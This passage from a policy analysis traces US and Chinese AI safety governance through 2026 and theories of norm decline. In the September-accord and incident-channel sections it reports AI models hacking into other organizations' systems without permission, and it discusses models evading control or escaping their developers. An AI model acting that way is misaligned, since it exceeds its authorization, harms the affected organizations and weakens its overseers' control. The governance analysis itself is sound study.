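Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the largest models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The order defined dangerous models as those that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. American policy therefore covered loss of control for about fifteen months. But the order only required these developers to provide information, and it gave officials no power to stop a release if they disliked the results.

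Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes as a pledge to remove "barriers to American leadership in artificial intelligence". Vance made his speech in Paris the following month.

Trump kept government testing, however. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House asked CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also proposed research on controlling AI systems and explaining their behaviour. The plan imposed no safety duties on developers and treated AI mainly as a race against China, but it preserved a testing programme that officials could build on when they became worried nine months later.

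### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes the company's claim that the model could find and exploit "zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser". A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public but shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to repair their own software. When the company wanted to give 70 more access, the White House objected. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve these users and the government. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial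 executives. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

Governments had heard warnings about AI and cyberattacks since at least 2023, but Mythos made the danger easy to check. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, organizations with access to it reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software. The firm adds that Google had, for the first time, identified an attacker using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw. These risks could worry people who did not believe in superintelligence, such as bankers. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms do better when the chain from cause to harm is short. This fits the case well, but only for cyberattacks, because nobody had demonstrated loss of control to officials in a comparable way.

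Domestic politics may have contributed. CSIS points out that congressional elections were due in November and that most Americans wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if this slowed innovation.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration was considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

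On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should go through a process and reach the public "after they've been proven safe", as new medicines do. Participants at Bletchley Park had discussed a similar rule but deferred it.

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May with technology executives beside him. He cancelled at the last minute, saying the order could hurt American competitiveness. The draft would have let the government examine models for 90 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, who had been Trump's main adviser on AI and still had influence, got this cut to 30 days. He also kept the arrangement voluntary, which some officials had opposed.

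Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has three parts:

- The government measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
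- A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to design the process. The Treasury was also to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

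Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a new law or existing statutory authority, and the order cites none. The clause therefore gave up little legal power, but it is evidence of how far the administration was willing to go, because Biden had found a statute to support compulsory reporting and Trump did not try to use it.

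The order also covers a narrow range of dangers, and its tests are only for cyber capabilities. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI was already testing for, or models that act against human intent. It mentions AI agents once, as tools criminals might use to break into computers.

### CAISI after the order

Trump's order does not name CAISI, but it requires officials to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's expertise was there. But Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that CAISI had to take down its May announcement soon after publishing it, while the White House worked on the order. A June directive restricted the centre further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White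 House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CAISI was also short of money and had trouble keeping a director. Congress had approved up to $10 million in January to expand it, but Goldman notes that even a conservative think tank considered this too little. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job within days of starting, and Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

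In September, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. Britain's institute had also moved closer to the prime minister, but the British government announced the move. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress or the public to check. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, had told Goldman in May that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool".

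### Export controls and a secret framework

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with extra safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the controls partly to a dispute over a flaw that might let adversaries bypass the model's safeguards. Biden's officials had planned export licences for advanced closed models in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew that plan in May.

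At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release in early July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without any basis in law. Its reasoning is that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic cannot treat a government request as voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that officials had taken over decisions about which organizations receive the newest models, but also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

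The public cannot easily settle the question, because the White House has kept the framework secret since finishing it in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It reportedly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, and a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers.

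### The September accord

Over the summer, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI models had hacked into other organizations' systems without permission. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the plan includes protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

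The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. They agreed to this after meeting the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

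Trump's accord is similar in form to Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023, although Microsoft and Amazon signed only Biden's. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, was broadly pleased with the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Support from a usual opponent of regulation suggests that the accord places few legally enforceable obligations on companies.

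### Did the administration adopt what it had rejected?

On 6 May, Goldman wrote that the administration was about to adopt many of Biden's policies after years of criticizing them, and Chowdhury called the change "a 180". A month later, CSIS argued nearly the opposite, that "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible, still controlled policy. The order's statement of purpose begins by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with regulation. The order was also unlikely to change much in practice, because five leading developers were already letting CAISI test their models.

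Goldman wrote before Trump signed the order, and CSIS does not discuss the export controls that followed. The written policy still supports CSIS's view, because Biden required the largest developers to report test results, whereas Trump's order and accord are voluntary. But in June officials went further than Biden, who never withdrew a finished model from the public.

That conduct is strong evidence of a return to frontier risk only if officials acted because of the risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened by the model and used it as a pretext to punish Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since it insisted on safeguards for military uses of Claude, and had tried to label it a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI suggests that the feud was not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had signed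 its own contract for classified Pentagon work. Worry about hacking explains why the government delayed both companies' models, and the feud could explain why it treated Anthropic so much more harshly.

Critics of the export controls objected to secrecy and arbitrary decisions, but mostly did not deny that governments have a role. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Many people in Washington's 2026 debate over frontier AI therefore accepted a greater duty for the state than the administration had in 2025.

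### What Washington accepts and leaves out

The administration now accepts that the risk is real, at least for cyberattacks, but its position on whether states have a duty to manage it is less settled. Officials test models, ask for delays and have legally restricted two models, but they describe the normal arrangement as voluntary and have not published any standard that a dangerous model would fail. Trump or a future president could drop the arrangement without repealing anything. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that Trump's readiness to change approach made policy hard to predict.

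The claim that states should act together is the part of the norm the administration accepts least. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would get early access under the framework, and British ministers spent weeks working to keep the access their testers already had. Export controls are designed to keep foreigners from getting a technology. Apart from the talks with China, the administration has treated frontier risk as a matter for the US government and US companies.

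Loss of control is the largest omission, as a comparison with other American measures shows.

| Measure | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | To report test results |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Research only | None |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | None |
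| California's law, in force since January 2026 | When a model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | To publish and follow a framework, and report incidents |

Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission. Axios noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying the industry might benefit from slowing or pausing development. Horowitz thought the companies had good reasons for alarm but also a commercial interest in advertising their models' abilities, which he considered a further reason for the government to run its own tests. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* judges from leaks that the August framework does not address many of the main safety concerns either.

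The September accord comes closer to addressing loss of control. The companies promised protections against unintended access, and an AI agent that enters a system nobody meant it to enter is a small example of loss of control. But the administration left those protections to the companies, and its own classified tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether it will hack unasked.

### State laws and bills in Congress

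American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One cause it lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement goes beyond the strongest summit text on this point, the Seoul ministers' promise, which left such models out.

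New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

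The governors of three American states signed laws on catastrophic AI risk after the Paris summit, while governments were dropping the subject from their joint declarations. Those laws bind most of the leading American developers, but a state governor cannot negotiate with China, and the federal government may still override the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the administration was planning a framework for overriding them as recently as December 2025, though the June order does not mention it.

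Proposals in Congress to impose federal duties on AI developers have usually also limited what states may do. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards so that rules would not vary by state.

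That bill would create the general duty on developers that Trump's order avoids. Other proposals are the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that the incident reporting bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it learns of a serious incident. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

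## Have US-China talks and the UN taken up what the summits dropped?

The Trump administration views frontier risk as a matter for Americans, but it made one exception in 2026, when it began to discuss AI's dangers with China. The frontier risk norm cannot work without both countries. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with tariff cuts and an extended trade truce.

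### What the two governments agreed in Washington

In May the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. Biden's officials had discussed AI risk with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before he left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's officials made the new AI talks part of trade negotiations. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement gives the AI talks senior officials who already meet regularly. It also ties the talks to a trade relationship that can change quickly, since the truce runs only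 until 10 January 2027. A tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if neither government had changed its mind about the risk.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal agreement on AI. The White House published a fact sheet on the results that night, and China published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. They are nearly identical, and both say the two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

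The two governments' accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name is not evidence that the two governments planned to discuss the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban.

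| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Bessent: human judgment in command, and people involved in major military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
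| Rules | Trump: no global regulation | Xi: more coordination against safety risks |

Unlike the Seoul ministers, neither government listed the risks it had in mind, and the Washington texts set no thresholds or duties for developers. Even a government that expected nothing worse than online fraud could have agreed to them. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who was more hopeful and thought that regular contact between officials and ways of managing crises could make the relationship more durable.

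### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical result of the talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", a direct line meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war.

An AI incident could easily cause such a misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without being told to, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. A prompt warning would help if they believed it. The example is plausible because American developers had disclosed several unauthorized intrusions by their models over the summer.

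But the two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough to count and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

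A more basic problem is that Washington can pass on only what it knows, and federal law does not generally require AI developers to report safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to do so, which is slow for a hotline. Both governments would also have reasons to keep quiet, since warning a rival that a model had escaped its developer's control would reveal how capable the model was.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If so, the dialogue matters more than the channel, because officials who met regularly could agree in advance on what they would report.

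The most detailed public agenda for those meetings came from the Chinese side, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account run by China's state broadcaster. The commentary drew on conversations with people involved in the negotiations and others who work on AI in both countries. A Chinese source said the two sides had little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November.

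The account suggested that the two governments first agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. The account argued that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which can't be built without reports. It also proposed giving more countries a say.

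This agenda is very close to the one that governments dropped after Seoul. The ministers there had promised to define severe risk before the Paris summit, but China did not join them. Two years later, a Chinese state media account proposed that China and the United States begin with the same question. But the agenda was unofficial, and no American official is known to have accepted it.

### What happened in November

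In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the talks.

Britain did not include China in the Bletchley Park discussion of testing AI models before release. By November 2026, an American administration that had rejected most of its predecessor's AI policy wanted to discuss such testing with China directly. But an exchange of best practices would not commit either government to test anything, or show either one whether the other's tests were any good.

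Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what these would be. The same day, Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

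Bessent reported a more definite result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would go further than Biden's understanding with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Bessent also did not explain what makes an action major or how much a person must do to be involved, so the agreement might allow an officer to approve a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice.

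It is uncertain whether the dialogue met by the end of November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri dated 24 November, had a caption that still described the next round as due that month. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. If officials did meet, they had made no well-publicized agreement by early December. The two countries' leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

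### More than misuse by outsiders

The American order of June 2026 covered only cyberattacks, while the talks with China have a wider scope on paper. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed at the White House in September that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He also said that AI must stay under human control. Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would be useful mainly for accidents and for models that act on their own, since an ordinary criminal's misuse of a chatbot would seldom require one government to alert the other.

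"Human control" has at least two meanings. It can mean that people, not machines, should decide whether to launch an attack or deny someone a loan. It can also mean that people are able to stop a model that is acting against their wishes. The frontier risk norm is mostly about the second meaning. A government could keep an officer in charge of every missile and still be unable to stop a model that escaped from a laboratory. Bessent's remarks about human judgment and military decisions fit the first meaning better. Xi's remarks are broad enough to cover both. Only the state broadcaster's account, which mentioned models escaping, clearly described the second.

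Biological and chemical weapons are missing from the public statements about the talks. This is surprising, because a pathogen made with AI's help would threaten both countries, and neither would give up any commercial or military advantage by discussing that threat. Officials may have discussed these weapons privately.

Competition limits what the two governments will tell each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent, the main American advocate of the talks, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If he is right, safety requires American developers to move fast, and a shared limit on the most capable models would be hard to accept.

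He seems to think the two aims are compatible. In his New York speech he said that the countries could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". "Responsibilities" is close to norm language, since it implies that the two leading powers owe something to others. Most of the rest of what he said would make sense without any norm, because two rivals can set up a hotline purely out of self-interest.

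### China's record

In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which addressed catastrophic harm from AI. In 2024 it attended the ministerial meeting in Seoul but did not join the statement, in which ministers described managing severe risks as "our role". It endorsed the texts of Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, which no longer covered such risks.

Despite this record, China may not have objected to the duty itself. It has acted on some of the same concerns at home, through its standards bodies and its companies' promises to test their models. It also supported both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, while the United States did not support the second.

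China did not publicly explain its absence from the Seoul statement, so any explanation is a guess. It may not have wanted foreigners to expect a say in how it tests Chinese models, since the ministers had promised to promote credible outside evaluations. Or it may have stayed out because the wording came partly from the testing statement, which the United States and its allies had written without China.

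The second explanation fits what China has said since 2023 about who should make the rules. In October of that year, shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed exclusive groups in AI. It took the same position on 16 November 2026, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it. The chip restrictions give China an obvious interest in that argument.

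Xi's remarks on human control also repeat an earlier Chinese position. The 2023 initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and China's delegate said the same at Bletchley Park. The change in 2026 was that Xi made the point to an American president twice in two months, after the United States and most other governments had left it out of their summit declarations. China's top leaders now express the norm's concern with control more consistently than their American counterparts do, although neither country has accepted a specific international duty to act on it.

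### The United Nations

The UN has a wider membership than the summits had. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had endorsed both in Paris six months earlier. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, but the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Governments and other participants discuss policy at the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027.

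Frontier risk is a side matter for both the UN dialogue and the UN panel. The General Assembly gave the dialogue many subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems and human oversight, but also human rights, open-source software and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. The panel's subject is just as broad. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope, so for now most of the scientific work on catastrophic risk remains with the body behind it, which Britain supports and the United States does not.

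The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty countries at a UN meeting that July, and the threats he named included none of the severe risks identified at Seoul. This is only one speech, but he spoke for more countries than had signed either text on frontier risk at Bletchley or Seoul.

The UN bodies also cover only civilian uses of AI, so they cannot deal with autonomy in major military actions. That is the only subject on which Bessent reported a definite agreement between Trump and Xi.

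The United States has opposed even this limited role. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The vote is good evidence that most states want a shared scientific source on AI. It is much weaker evidence that they are concerned about frontier risk, because a government could vote for the panel in the hope of learning about jobs or farming.

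### China's new organization and the G20

The aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026 and based in China, are closer to those of the New Delhi summit than to those of Bletchley Park. When Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai a year earlier, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. He also spoke of balancing development with security. Security could include frontier risk, but that was not the reason for founding the organization.

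The organization might still affect the norm. A country that relies on Chinese models and training may look to China for safety standards too, and China could use the organization to spread its view that AI must remain under human control. But China would have to be willing to ask members for something in return, which might discourage governments that joined for the technology.

The G20 is a better size for negotiation than the UN, and it includes both critical states, the US and China, as well as several large developing countries. But its leaders do not meet until mid-December, in Miami, and the host has just repeated that he opposes global AI regulation. The group is more likely to take up frontier risk under Britain's presidency in 2027, when Andy Burnham hopes to develop a "new global code". Even then, Burnham would need the agreement of governments that did not join the Seoul statement,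 including China, and of an American president who may prefer to deal with Xi alone.

### A norm divided between forums

Discussion of frontier risk has partly moved to new forums, but none has taken over all of it. The United States and China discuss testing, incidents and human control with each other. The UN and the summit series bring together many more governments, which mostly discuss access to AI and its effects on society.

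There is a good case for this division. The dialogue with China is a small version of the separate security talks that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended after the Paris summit. If American and Chinese developers remain well ahead of all others, an effective agreement between their governments would reduce the danger more than a declaration with ninety signatures that does not mention the danger.

That argument depends on the agreement being effective, and so far the two governments have promised only to talk and to warn each other. They have set no standard for what makes a model dangerous. The Seoul ministers did not set one either, but they publicly accepted a role in managing the risk and gave themselves a deadline. Other governments could have held them to both commitments but did not.

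Because the talks are private, they also leave out the other states that accepted the norm in 2023 and 2024. Australia, Kenya and Japan have not renounced what they signed in Seoul, but they are not part of the US-China dialogue and have not been asked to repeat the commitment at the forums they do attend. An American or Chinese model that escaped human control could still harm their companies and hospitals, and the two governments have announced no plan to warn other countries.

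## How can a dying norm be told from a dormant one?

Most of the governments that accepted the frontier risk norm in Seoul have since said little about it, and few, if any, have openly renounced it. They may have given it up, or they may have had no recent reason to mention it. Since the 2000s, political scientists have studied how norms weaken, but mostly in cases where a government broke a norm or argued against it, so their work is less helpful for a norm that governments neglect.

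### How norms weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends with internalization, but McKeown's thesis *Norm regress* (2007), whose argument he published as an article in 2009, described how a norm can decline even after that stage. He studied the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued that senior members of the Bush administration were "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary weapon against terrorists until many Americans accepted it. The norm against torture then faced a crisis of legitimacy inside the country. Most of the world still thought the ban was right, but he warned that more torture by liberal states could cause the same crisis internationally.

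In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that the American public's apathy is poor evidence about an international norm, and that McKeown should have looked at how other states reacted. She also suspected that a government that breaks a norm may damage its own moral authority more than it damages the norm. But she agreed that breaking a norm and denying the breach differs from claiming that the norm no longer applies. If such a claim does more harm, campaigners who force a government to state its policy openly could make things worse.

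Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, put more weight on what other states do. They argue that a norm erodes when a state breaks it without penalty, which leads others to do the same, and that it has gone when people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. Their later article, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), asks why some norms die while others only shrink. When the challengers are stronger than the defenders, a precise norm in a changing environment tends to die, because nobody can reinterpret exact wording to fit the new conditions. A vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope. The frontier risk norm is vague, but the technology it concerns changes from month to month, so neither prediction fits it well.

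Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that scholars are usually wrong to conclude that a norm has died. They re-examined four norms that others had pronounced dead or dying, including the torture ban and the norm against using mercenaries, and found that states had modified or replaced them or that the norms had become obsolete. A norm belongs to a larger structure of rules and can survive a good deal of non-compliance, and some norms that seem to be declining reappear later in a modified form. This is a useful warning against declaring a norm dead too early, but the conclusion depends partly on the definition of death. Very few norms will ever die if a norm must first cease "to exist in any form". Knowing that some version of a norm may return also does little to help a government predict whether others will act on the norm next year.

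### Disputes about validity and disputes about application

Arguing about a norm does not always weaken it. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish disputes over a norm's validity (whether it should bind anyone) from disputes over its application (whether it covers a particular situation and what it then requires).

A dispute about how a norm applies can leave the norm intact because both sides accept it. The drafters of a rule cannot foresee every case, so people have to argue about new ones. A government that says a rule does not cover its case concedes that the rule exists, and the argument often clarifies what the rule means.

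Their example is the responsibility to protect. In 2005 United Nations members agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should step in if it fails badly. When a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers turned away foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked this responsibility. Other governments did not accept that it applied. Their refusal clarified that the norm generally does not cover natural disasters, without anyone having to question the duty itself.

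The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade no country was whaling commercially. Later the dispute moved from how the ban applied to whether it was justified, and observers began to describe the ban as close to collapse.

In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) studied six norms. They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed their validity, but stayed robust when challengers disputed how they applied, unless those disputes became permanent. In the four contemporary cases, challengers turned against the norm itself because they thought international institutions treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases (privateering and the slave trade, according to PRIF's *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*), the challengers' relative power mattered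 more.

According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, disputes about how to apply a norm are most common when the norm is abstract and requires states to act rather than refrain from acting. "States should manage catastrophic risks" fits both conditions, so governments were always likely to disagree about whether it means licensing models or testing them by agreement. Such disagreement is hardly a sign of decline. But a government that drops the subject disputes neither the norm's validity nor its application, so the theory is much less help in judging that case.

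### Dormancy is a working definition

Dormancy is not an established category in research on norms, so the definition used here is a working one. The closest published wording is in *How Norms Die* (2014), where the philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote that reports of a norm's death are often exaggerated because "norms can be latent, then resurrected". He did not develop the idea into a theory with signs for recognising a dormant norm.

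Under the related legal concept of desuetude, a rule can lapse through long disuse if other states accept the disuse. Sean Watts, writing for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, explains why desuetude is hard to establish. A state may ignore a rule out of negligence, because breaking it suited its interests on that occasion, or because it no longer feels bound, and only the last of these counts against the rule. For example, the Geneva Conventions let a neutral country supervise how the warring parties treat prisoners and civilians. States have reportedly used this system in only five conflicts since 1949. Watts considers it one of the strongest candidates for desuetude, yet any government at war could still use it. The summit declarations on AI were never binding, so desuetude is only an analogy for what may happen to them.

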